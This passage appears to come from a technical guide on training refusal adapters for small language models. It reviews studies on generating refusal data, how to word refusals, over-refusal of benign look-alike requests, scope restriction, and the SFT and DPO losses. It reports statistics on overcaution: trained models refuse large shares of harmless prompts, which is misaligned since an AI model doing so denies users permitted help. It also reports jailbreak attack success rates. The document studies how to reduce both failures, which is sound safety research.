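The discriminator's prompt stays fixed. When the researchers optimized it too, the discriminator drifted from separating real from synthetic queries to separating harmless from harmful ones. The two tasks are easy to confuse because every real query in the set is harmless and every synthetic one is unsafe.

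Lakara and colleagues used the data to train detectors for two rules. The off-topic set had 250 harmless and 250 synthetic unsafe queries. The prompt-injection set, which covered attempts to make an app ignore its instructions, had 500 of each. They tested the detectors only on real queries labelled by people. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

| Detector | Off-topic, macro F1 | Prompt injection, macro F1 |
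|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, not fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 with a written prompt | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 1B, data from one pass of the generator | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 1B, data from the full pipeline | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The prompt-injection result is strong for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1,000 training examples. The off-topic result is less impressive. The test had 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries, so a detector that labeled every query safe would be right 77% of the time. The fine-tuned model was right 76% of the time, though it did detect some of the unsafe queries. Fence also produces only prompts, which are enough for a detector, but a developer building a refusal adapter still has to add the responses.

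### Refusals from the model itself

ThinkSafe gets the responses from the model that will be trained. Lee and colleagues put an instruction in front of each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The model writes a refusal, and the researchers discard any response that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe. They then remove the instruction and train a LoRA adapter on the original prompt with the refusal, so that the model learns to refuse without being told to. They also include benign prompts, which the model answers without an added instruction.

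The argument for this method is that it changes the model as little as possible. Let p be the model's distribution of responses to a prompt, α the probability that one of those responses passes the filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the responses that pass. For any other source r whose responses all pass,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the same for every source. The second term is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own filtered responses are the safe responses closest to what it already writes. The refusal instruction shifts the distribution somewhat, so ThinkSafe's refusals are only near this optimum. A small change in distribution doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to refuse.

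Sampling without the instruction and keeping the safe responses would match p⁺ exactly, but it yields few examples for the prompts where they matter most. Lee and colleagues tried a version that kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept, so the training set consists mostly of prompts the model already refuses. This version brought no improvement on Qwen3 8B.

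The table shows results, in percent, before and after ThinkSafe training. The first three columns after the model name give the ASR, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The over-refusal column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
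|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.4 → 40.4 | 66.5 → 33.9 | 52.8 → 38.0 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67.3 → 53.0 | 82.1 → 74.1 | 51.6 → 40.5 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.7 → 28.7 | 36.1 → 9.6 | 51.1 → 29.2 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.2 → 9.6 | 8.3 → 0.3 | 43.0 → 7.5 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1 → 9.1 | 4.5 → 0.3 | 38.4 → 7.4 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |

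ThinkSafe caused little over-refusal at any size, but it worked much better at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 or 1.5 billion. The filter accepted over 95% of Qwen3 0.6B's refusals, so a lack of training data doesn't explain that model's weak result. The same guard model filtered the data and judged the results, which could have inflated the scores, but filtering with WildGuard instead gave nearly the same scores.

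Training Qwen3 0.6B on 1,000 stock refusals lowered its StrongReject ASR to 11.8%, compared with 33.9% for ThinkSafe, but the model then refused 83.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. Using refusals from another small model also worked poorly. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning performance when the researchers trained it on responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

The method takes little time and compute to try. For Qwen3 0.6B, generating the data took 27 minutes and training took 2.6 hours on two data-center graphics cards. A plain instruction to refuse worked best at this size. Asking the model to assess the risks or the user's intent gave worse results.

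ThinkSafe relies on the model's existing ability to refuse, which a model without earlier safety training may lack. It may also fail to produce acceptable refusals for many prompts when the policy is narrower than general harm. *Safety for Whom?* applied the same approach to political persuasion with Qwen3 8B. About 20% of roughly 40,000 prompts yielded no accepted refusal on the first attempt, whereas ThinkSafe's filter had rejected only 0.16% of the same model's responses to general harmful prompts. The filters differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Dropping the failed prompts might remove the hardest examples. Retrying them with progressively stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

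Training on the completed set raised refusal of the targeted political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised refusal of safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. The training set therefore needs permitted prompts as well as complete coverage of the disallowed ones.

### How to word a refusal

Most refusals in training data begin with a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what each part teaches a model.

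The researchers took 256 harmful prompts with refusals from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each refusal in three versions, with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. The researchers mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on it, keeping all other settings the same. They started from pretrained models without instruction tuning so that earlier refusal training would not affect the results.

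The tests included two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of benign look-alikes, XSTest and OKTest. "Where can I shoot a good photo?" is a typical look-alike. The table gives the share of look-alikes each model answered and its ASR on MaliciousInstruct, both in percent. On AdvBench the ASR was at most 5% in every case.

| Model | Look-alikes answered: statement | Both | Rationale | ASR: statement | Both | Rationale |
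|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 42 | 49 | 69 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40 | 48 | 69 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 52 | 76 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 47 | 71 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 40 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 48 | 68 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 52 | 71 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57 | 49 | 76 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the rationale alone let every model answer more look-alikes than training on both parts, by about 20 percentage points. The two smallest models gained as much as the larger ones, but they also had the highest ASRs on MaliciousInstruct. When Kim and Kim had GPT-5.1 judge the responses again, the ASRs for the rationale alone and for both parts differed by at most 3 points. They report this check only for the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so a developer working with a smaller model should measure the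 difference in ASR directly.

Part of the gain may come from how they counted refusals. Their judge counted an answer to a look-alike as a refusal if it contained an apology or a warning, even when the requested information followed. The judge's labels agreed well with those of human raters, who had similarly strict instructions. Still, some of the "refusals" may have been useful answers with an unnecessary apology.

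The effect probably occurs because a stock opening lets the model commit to refusing at the first token. After training on both the refusal statement and the rationale, Llama 3.1 8B had almost no uncertainty about its first token on harmful prompts, with an entropy of 0.04 against 1.11 after training on the rationale alone. The model seems to base that choice on single alarming words. In one experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of look-alikes containing it, down from 88%, while the rate barely changed for look-alikes containing "drug", "kill" or "steal".

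Even an opening that isn't a refusal can make a model answer fewer look-alikes. Starting every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 65% to 45%. Replacing the original refusal statements with 15 differently worded ones raised the share from 40% to 55%, still below the 65% for the rationale alone. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the response raised it to 56%.

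Naming the requested action in the rationale helped further. Llama 3.1 8B answered 75% of the look-alikes with rationales such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", against 63% with "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". But the ASR on MaliciousInstruct was 5% with the specific wording and 2% with the generic one. Rationales cut to their first sentence worked about as well as full ones on all four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which helps keep replies quick on a phone.

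Leaving out the statement did not make the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Across four harder tests, the average ASR for Llama 3.1 8B was 20% with the rationale alone and 21% with both parts. General ability was also similar on average, though Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.2 on the GSM8K arithmetic test with the rationale alone and 76.1 with both.

These results suggest replacing the bank's "I can't recommend a fund, but I can explain how they differ" with something like "Choosing a fund for your savings depends on your income, debts and plans, so it calls for a licensed adviser. I can explain how the two funds differ." The new version gives a reason specific to the request and has no stock opening. If the bank wants an explicit "I can't", the phrase can go at the end. A test based on refusal phrases, like Paramkusham's, might count the new wording as a failure to refuse, so the developer needs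 a judge that evaluates the whole response.

How much the wording matters is less clear for an adapter on a model that has already had instruction and refusal training. The released Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, answered 83% of the look-alikes and had an ASR of 4% on MaliciousInstruct, better on both counts than the researchers' own rationale-trained model. A developer can compare wordings before training by putting a few example refusals in the prompt. In Kim and Kim's test of this method, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of look-alikes with rationale-only examples and 59% with examples that had both parts.

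### How many examples are enough

In 2023, many open chat models had almost no safety training. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on general instructions alone, read 50 of its responses to malicious instructions, and found that 44 were unsafe. They then added 100 to 2,000 refusals, written by GPT-3.5 and reviewed by hand, to 20,000 general examples. Between 500 and 1,000 refusals were enough to make the model's responses much less harmful. This result is the origin of the often-repeated figure of about 3% safety data. The fine-tuning used an adapter with a rank of only 4, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

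With 2,000 refusals, however, the model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 benign look-alikes. The experiments of Kim and Kim suggest that wording was partly to blame, since about 89% of the refusals in that dataset open with a refusal statement and continue with a rationale. They also varied the number of safety examples. These are the shares of look-alikes that Llama 3.1 8B answered, in percent:

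| Safety examples | Statement | Both | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46 | 40 | 65 |
| 512 | 32 | 37 | 71 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 36 | 67 |
| 2,048 | 18 | 34 | 66 |

More statement-only examples made over-refusal much worse, while more rationales did not worsen it on this model. On Qwen2.5 7B, though, adding examples to rationale-only training lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 71% to 56%. With 256 examples, every version already had an attack success rate of 5% or less on AdvBench, so more examples could do little to improve refusal of direct requests.

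Defending against jailbreaks probably takes more data. After training on 256 rationales, Llama 3.1 8B still had an ASR of 25% on HarmBench and 17% on WildJailbreak. Lee and colleagues tested SafePath, which trains a reasoning model to begin with a fixed sentence about safety when a prompt is harmful. Qwen3 8B trained with SafePath had an ASR on WildJailbreak of 39.5% with 400 examples and 20.0% with the much larger set of prompts used for ThinkSafe.

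Very small training sets can change a model's behaviour, but not reliably. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained seven models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 80 refusals and 80 ordinary responses. They measured how often each model called a web-retrieval tool in response to a harmful request, which did not appear in the training examples. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points and nearly all benign calls remained. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its benign calls fell from 100% to 81%. Two larger models stopped using the tool for benign requests altogether. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

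None of these experiments varied the number of examples on a model under 4 billion parameters, and Bianchi and colleagues said they did not know whether the number needed depends on model size. The best available guide comes from models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, where 256 rationales mixed with four times as many ordinary instructions gave ASRs of 10% or less on direct requests. A developer could start with a set of that size and add examples as long as refusal keeps improving on the held-out categories and the model still answers benign look-alikes.

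## Teaching the module what not to refuse

A model trained only on disallowed requests paired with refusals sees no examples of when to answer. The bank's rule is about recommendations, but a model could fit the same training examples equally well by refusing anything that mentions a fund. Adding permitted requests to the training data discourages this shortcut, most directly when those requests mention a fund without asking for a recommendation.

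*C-ΔΘ* (2026) shows that training only on refusals can cause severe over-refusal. For each of six models and five categories of harm, the researchers trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on about 700 refusals and no permitted requests. The adapters refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of benign ones.

Mixing ordinary instructions into the training data only partly prevents over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. All three then refused more than 20% of benign requests that resemble disallowed ones.

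### Why refusal spreads

A training step on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. Let z(x) be the model's scores for the first token of its response to prompt x, J(x) the derivatives of those scores with respect to the trained weights, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to z(x). A step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJ(x)ᵀg. For another prompt x′, the scores therefore change by approximately

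Δz(x′) ≈ −η J(x′)J(x)ᵀg = −η K(x′, x)g

The matrix K(x′, x) measures how strongly training on x carries over to x′. If K is large for a disallowed request and its look-alike, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 disallowed prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K between disallowed prompts and look-alikes stayed high throughout refusal training, so the training did little to separate them.

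Single words seem to cause much of this coupling, as Kim and Kim's experiment with "shoot" suggested. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that verbs like "kill" appear in safety data mostly alongside refusals. In "How can I kill a Python process?", the noun "process" makes the request harmless. They found that Qwen2.5 7B paid less attention to such nouns in harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones than in clearly safe or unsafe prompts. Strengthening attention to the nouns did not fix the refusals, so the low attention may be a symptom rather than the cause.

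### Four matched prompts

A developer can rule out shortcuts by writing prompts in matched sets. This set is for the bank's rule against recommending a particular product:

| Prompt | Correct behaviour | Shortcut: refuse on "fund" | Shortcut: refuse on "should I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly permitted: "What is an index fund?" | Answer | Wrong | Right |
| Permitted but alarming: "Which of these two funds should I expect higher fees from?" | Answer | Wrong | Wrong |
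| Plainly disallowed: "Which of these two funds should I put my savings in?" | Refuse | Right | Right |
| Disallowed, in general terms: "Is the first fund or the second a better home for a careful saver's money?" | Refuse | Right | Wrong |

If the training data contained only the plainly disallowed prompt and others like it, both shortcuts would fit it perfectly. The question about fees is the most useful addition because it begins with the same seven words as the disallowed request, so an adapter can fit both examples only by using the words that follow. The question about a careful saver prevents the opposite mistake, in which the adapter refuses personal questions but gives the same advice when the customer asks about someone else.

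### Refusing part of a topic

*Safety for Whom?* applied this idea on a large scale. The goal was for Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political propaganda, manipulation and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about the same events and politicians. A civics tutor might need a boundary like this. The researchers built several classes of training data and combined them in different mixtures:

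| Class of prompt | Examples | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for political persuasion | 32,000–40,000 | Refusal | Cross-entropy |
| Disallowed halves of matched pairs | 36,883 | Refusal | Cross-entropy |
| Permitted halves of matched pairs | about 5,000 | Answer | KL penalty |
| Alarming but harmless requests | 11,955 | Answer | KL penalty |
| General benign requests from SafeChain | about 5,000 | Answer | KL penalty |

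The permitted and disallowed prompts in each pair share a subject but make different requests. In one pair, the permitted prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the disallowed prompt asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious.

The alarming but harmless requests come in 18 types. Words with two meanings and figures of speech make up nearly half of them. Other types include violent verbs applied to objects, political metaphors, and sensitive terms in a professional setting, such as morphine in a chemistry course. A guard model removed 157 generated prompts that it classified as harmful, and another 63 because Qwen3 had not given an acceptable answer.

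Cross-entropy is the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. On permitted requests, the researchers instead penalized the adapter for changing the base model's behaviour. At each token position, let p(v) be the probability that the frozen model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability with the adapter switched on. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

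where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the frozen model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that begins an answer and 0.1 to one that begins a refusal. If the adapter shifts these to 0.5 each, the penalty is 0.37. If it swaps them, the penalty is 1.76. The frozen probabilities come from the same model with its adapter switched off, so training doesn't need a second copy in memory.

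The adapter had rank 32. The table gives results in percent after 12 passes over the training data, averaged over two runs. The paired prompts were held out from training. The unsafe-response rate averages results on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, which test general harms and not political persuasion.

| Training data | Political requests refused | Disallowed halves refused | Permitted halves refused | Unsafe responses, general harms | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
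|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | – | – | 26.3 | 2.0 |
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 95.6 | 63.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| Refusals and general requests, answered by Qwen3 itself | 76.0 | 89.8 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Refusals, general requests answered by another model, and permitted halves | 74.8 | 87.4 | 1.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

When trained only on refusals, the adapter refused most of the permitted questions in the pairs. Adding general benign requests to the training data nearly eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but the adapter still refused 31% of the permitted questions in the pairs. Adding the pairs' permitted questions to the training data almost eliminated these refusals.

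The rows aren't a clean comparison, because the refusals-only run used a refusal set completed by retries, while the other two used a smaller set from a single attempt. Closer comparisons show the same pattern. After four passes, adding the permitted halves reduced refusals on the permitted side from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals on the disallowed side fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. XSTest over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when Qwen3's own answers to the general requests replaced another model's.

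The permitted halves reduce refusals only near the boundary they mark. After 12 passes, they had cut refusals on the permitted side from 53.0% to 4.6% but left XSTest over-refusal at 13.2%. The alarming but harmless requests did reduce XSTest over-refusal, so a developer needs both kinds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still refused 28.7% of permitted halves, down from 82.0%, so some models evidently need more than 5,000 pairs. The tests included no model below 7 billion parameters.

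ThinkSafe, which trains on the model's own filtered refusals, did better on general harms. On the same base model, its unsafe-response rate averaged 5.6% across the three benchmarks, and it refused only 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. None of the political mixtures in the table had both rates this low. But ThinkSafe had the advantage of training on general harmful prompts, and the comparison doesn't show how its adapter would handle the political pairs.

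### Separating look-alikes before refusal training

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the coupling K directly by adding a contrastive stage before refusal training. This stage uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, without responses. It adjusts the model's internal states at one middle layer (layer 13 in Qwen2.5 1.5B) to move the two groups apart.

For each pair of prompts, the loss compares the cosine similarity of their internal states with a target. Two prompts from the same group should have a similarity of at least 0.75, and two from different groups at most 0.25. Pairs that already meet the target add nothing to the loss, and pairs further from it add more. Layers above 13 stay frozen. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, three passes took less than a minute. The second stage is the same refusal training as before, with a rank-8 LoRA adapter.

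These are the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, in percent. The first five columns give the share of benign look-alikes the model answered, and the last gives how often a guard model judged its responses to harmful requests safe.

| Training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 73 | 88 | 72 | 75 | 75 | 72 |
| Refusal training with XSTest look-alikes added | 75 | 90 | 69 | 76 | 75 | 77 |
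| Contrastive stage, then refusal training | 98 | 98 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 81 |

This is the most direct evidence that a model of this size can learn the distinction. The XSTest score is weak evidence because those prompts were in the training data, but the share of look-alikes the model answered also rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on each of the last three benchmarks. The model also became safer. Its general knowledge declined slightly, with scores falling from 59% to 58% on MMLU and from 41% to 38% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

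These results call for caution, partly because the paper reports an OR-Bench score of 83% in its main results and 93% in its ablations for what appears to be the same configuration. The contrastive stage also changed the model's full weights, so the result is a new base model with an adapter on top. Lu and colleagues expect the stage to work with LoRA but have not tested it, so a deployer who wants a detachable module can't yet count on these gains.

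Small differences in the table may also be noise. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that, for classifiers trained to detect unsafe prompts, over-refusal on unfamiliar data varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8.8 to 19.6 percentage points. The changes of 1 to 3 points from adding XSTest look-alikes to refusal training could easily be chance.

Those look-alikes made up only about 1% of the training data, which may be why they had so little effect. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary instructions with prompts from OR-Bench, keeping the training set at 21,000 examples. Qwen2.5 7B then answered 76% of the OR-Bench look-alikes, up from 34%. The training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, so the gain on other look-alikes is probably smaller.

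Their own method, semantic routing calibration, needs no further training. It finds attention heads that react more strongly to a harmless noun in an alarming sentence than to a harmful noun in the same place. When the first token of a response leans towards refusal, the method weakens those heads and blends in scores from a second run of the unmodified model with a safety instruction. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the share of look-alikes answered rose from 72% to 87% on OR-Bench and from 75% to 89% on OKTest, while the share of safe responses rose from 72% to 77%. These results are slightly better than the contrastive stage's on look-alikes and slightly worse on safety. But the app needs access to individual attention heads and must run the model twice on requests that trigger the method. Another run-time remedy is a gate that switches on the refusal adapter only for risky requests.

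### Does benign data weaken refusal?

In *Safety for Whom?*, the rate of unsafe responses to general harms was 0.2% after training on refusals only, and 19% to 21% when the mixture included benign data. This seems to support the objection, but the refusals-only adapter had never trained on those harms. It avoided unsafe responses by refusing almost anything that looked risky, including 70% of the safe XSTest prompts. Benign data removed most of this accidental protection, so the rate rose back towards the base model's 26.3%. A deployer who needs protection from general harms should include general harmful prompts in the training set, as ThinkSafe does, instead of relying on training for a narrow policy to cover them.

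The general benign data had a much smaller effect on requests that the policy targets. With the same refusal set, Qwen3 8B refused 83.4% of political requests without this data and 84.2% with it, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 56.0% without it and 54.4% with it. Adding the permitted halves of pairs reduced refusals on the disallowed halves by 3 to 4 percentage points in each of three comparisons, but barely affected unsafe responses to general harms.

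In several runs, over-refusal fell with further training, but unsafe responses increased. A developer should therefore save the adapter after each pass and use both measures to choose between versions. If the module starts refusing fewer disallowed requests, it makes sense to add more disallowed prompts close to the boundary, such as the question about a careful saver, before removing any benign data.

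### Refusal by scope

Some deployers want a model to answer questions in one domain and decline everything else. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, in *Scoping LLMs*, compare this to the security practice of denying access by default. An organization can describe what its assistant is for more easily than it can list every misuse. Under such a rule, a bank's assistant would refuse to write a harmless poem.

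This changes which look-alikes the training data needs. The assistant should decline "How do I write a Python function for compound interest?", which only resembles a banking question, but answer "I dropped my card at the dentist's, what now?", which is about a lost bank card despite mentioning a dentist. Look-alikes built around words such as "kill" instead test the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

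The cheapest approach is a system prompt, an instruction that the app puts before every conversation. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, used system prompts to set up 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank. The off-topic questions came from MMLU, and a second version disguised them as questions within the assistant's scope. These are the English results for Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, in percent:

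| Model | In-scope questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74 | 37 | 2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98 | 60 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88 | 99 | 46 |

The two smallest models answered most off-topic questions, even undisguised ones. Reasoning greatly improved the 4-billion-parameter model, which then refused 92% of undisguised off-topic questions, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell to 3%. A small model evidently needs training or a detector to stay within its scope.

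Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 2,048 in-scope prompts with answers and 2,048 out-of-scope prompts with the response "I cannot answer that." On Mistral 7B, training on more varied rejections helped the adapters refuse unfamiliar kinds of request. An adapter that learned to reject two kinds of task, mathematics and program execution, refused 95% of new examples of those tasks but only 28% of requests of other kinds. With six kinds of rejected task, the figures were 99% and 52%. The accepted tasks differed too, so variety may not explain the whole gain, but more varied rejections also helped in tests where the accepted task stayed the same. The number of examples mattered less, and some methods worked with as few as 128.

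When a model's scope is narrow, its training data needs examples of refusing requests just outside that scope. For example, if a model should summarize only news, the refusals should include requests to summarize other kinds of text. Supervised fine-tuning did poorly on such requests when the training data left them out.

Yunis and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a LoRA method that pushes the model's internal states for rejected prompts away from their original values. It generalized better when trained on few rejected topics, refusing 79% and 96% of unfamiliar requests in the two Mistral experiments. But the model often "refuses" by repeating a meaningless phrase, which the app would have to catch and replace with a fixed message.

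Results were generally worse on smaller models. Yunis and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that scoping improved with size and that probes did badly at small sizes. Delcourt and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the internal states of Llama 3.2 to admit only science and technology questions. It cut accuracy on all other subjects to 5% or less, as intended, but it also cut accuracy on the permitted subjects by 6.5% on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 18% on the 1-billion-parameter one. At 1 billion parameters, a probe is therefore a less attractive first choice for enforcing a scope than for detecting general harms. A LoRA adapter trained on many kinds of off-topic request is a reasonable alternative, provided it also works on topics held out of training.

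## Training the refusal adapter

Each training step computes a loss, a number that falls as the model fits the examples better, and adjusts the adapter's weights to reduce it. Most published refusal training uses the loss from either supervised fine-tuning, which needs only safe responses, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs preference pairs.

### The supervised loss

The model reads a prompt x followed by its safe response y, with the adapter switched on. At each position in the response, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is low when the tokens of the safe response have high probabilities:

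L_SFT = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model with its adapter and T is the number of tokens in the response. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write refusals rather than requests.

Suppose the bank's safe response begins with "Choosing", and the base model gives that token a probability of 0.02. The token adds −log 0.02 = 3.91 to the summed loss. If training raises its probability to 0.6, it adds 0.51. Later tokens usually start with a lower loss because the earlier words of the refusal make them easier to predict. Much of the training therefore goes toward raising the probability of the first few tokens, which may be why the opening words of a refusal had such a large effect in Kim and Kim's experiments.

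The first training step changes only B, because B starts at zero and so A doesn't affect the output yet. Later steps change both matrices.

This loss never uses an unsafe response. Unsafe responses become less likely only because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one.

### The DPO loss

Preference training used to take two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss.

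They started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. For a refusal adapter, the reference is normally the base model with the adapter switched off. The model that best meets this goal is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

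r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

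L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))])

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The quantity inside σ is the margin.

In an example with β = 0.1, the safe response in one of the bank's preference pairs has a log-ratio of +2 partway through training, so it is about 7.4 times as likely with the adapter as under the base model. The unsafe response has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely as before. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. The gradient then raises the probability of the safe response and lowers that of the unsafe one, with a weight of β × σ(−0.5) = 0.038.

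| Situation | Log-ratio, safe response | Log-ratio, unsafe response | Margin | Loss | Weight of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| The step above | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Wrong response favoured | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |

The weight is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. A larger β shrinks the weight sooner, so the adapter tends to stay closer to the base model. For example, at β = 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5, and the weight falls to about 15% of its starting value.

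If the DPO loss stays at 0.693 (ln 2), the model has learned nothing from the preference pairs. The margin between chosen and rejected responses is still zero, and the model ranks only about half the pairs correctly. The loss stalled there when Paramkusham applied DPO to models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. The developer should check the loss in the first few hundred steps.

The loss can also fall while the safe response becomes less likely than it was under the base model. This happens in the third row of the table, where the loss is the same as in the second row because the probability of the unsafe response has fallen further. The lost probability has gone to other text, which may be neither a refusal nor an answer, so it makes sense to log the two ratios separately and read some of the outputs. When the model did not write the responses in the data, Rafailov and colleagues advise supervised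 training on the preferred ones first, with the resulting model as the reference. The reference then needs a frozen copy of the adapter from that training, because switching the adapter off would give the base model instead.

### Adapter settings

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested how an adapter's rank and position affect refusal training, though on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. *SHARD* (2026) used one set of adapter settings for supervised safety training on models of up to 27 billion parameters. The table compares the settings from both papers with those from three papers in earlier sections. Paramkusham's row is for task adapters, and the others are for safety training.

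| Source | Model size, billions | Rank r | α | α/r | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | 7–8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0.00001 | Not stated |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 7–14 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| *Safety for Whom?* | 7–8 | 32 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | Up to 12 |
| *SHARD* | Up to 27 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| Paramkusham | 1–2.6 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 0.0002 | 3 |

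Rank seems to matter little. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests, rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and performance on competition mathematics, and close to the best for science questions. Mou and colleagues also found slight effects, but in their tests very low ranks reduced general ability a little more and very high ranks weakened the safety gain. Both groups appear to have kept α at 16 while changing the rank, so the multiplier α/r fell as the rank rose. Some of the apparent effect of rank may therefore come from the multiplier.

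The rank-1 result also comes from an easy task. Every training example paired a harmful request with a one-sentence thought and a refusal, and the tests included no harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. An adapter that has to distinguish a question about a fund's fees from a request to choose a fund may need a higher rank.

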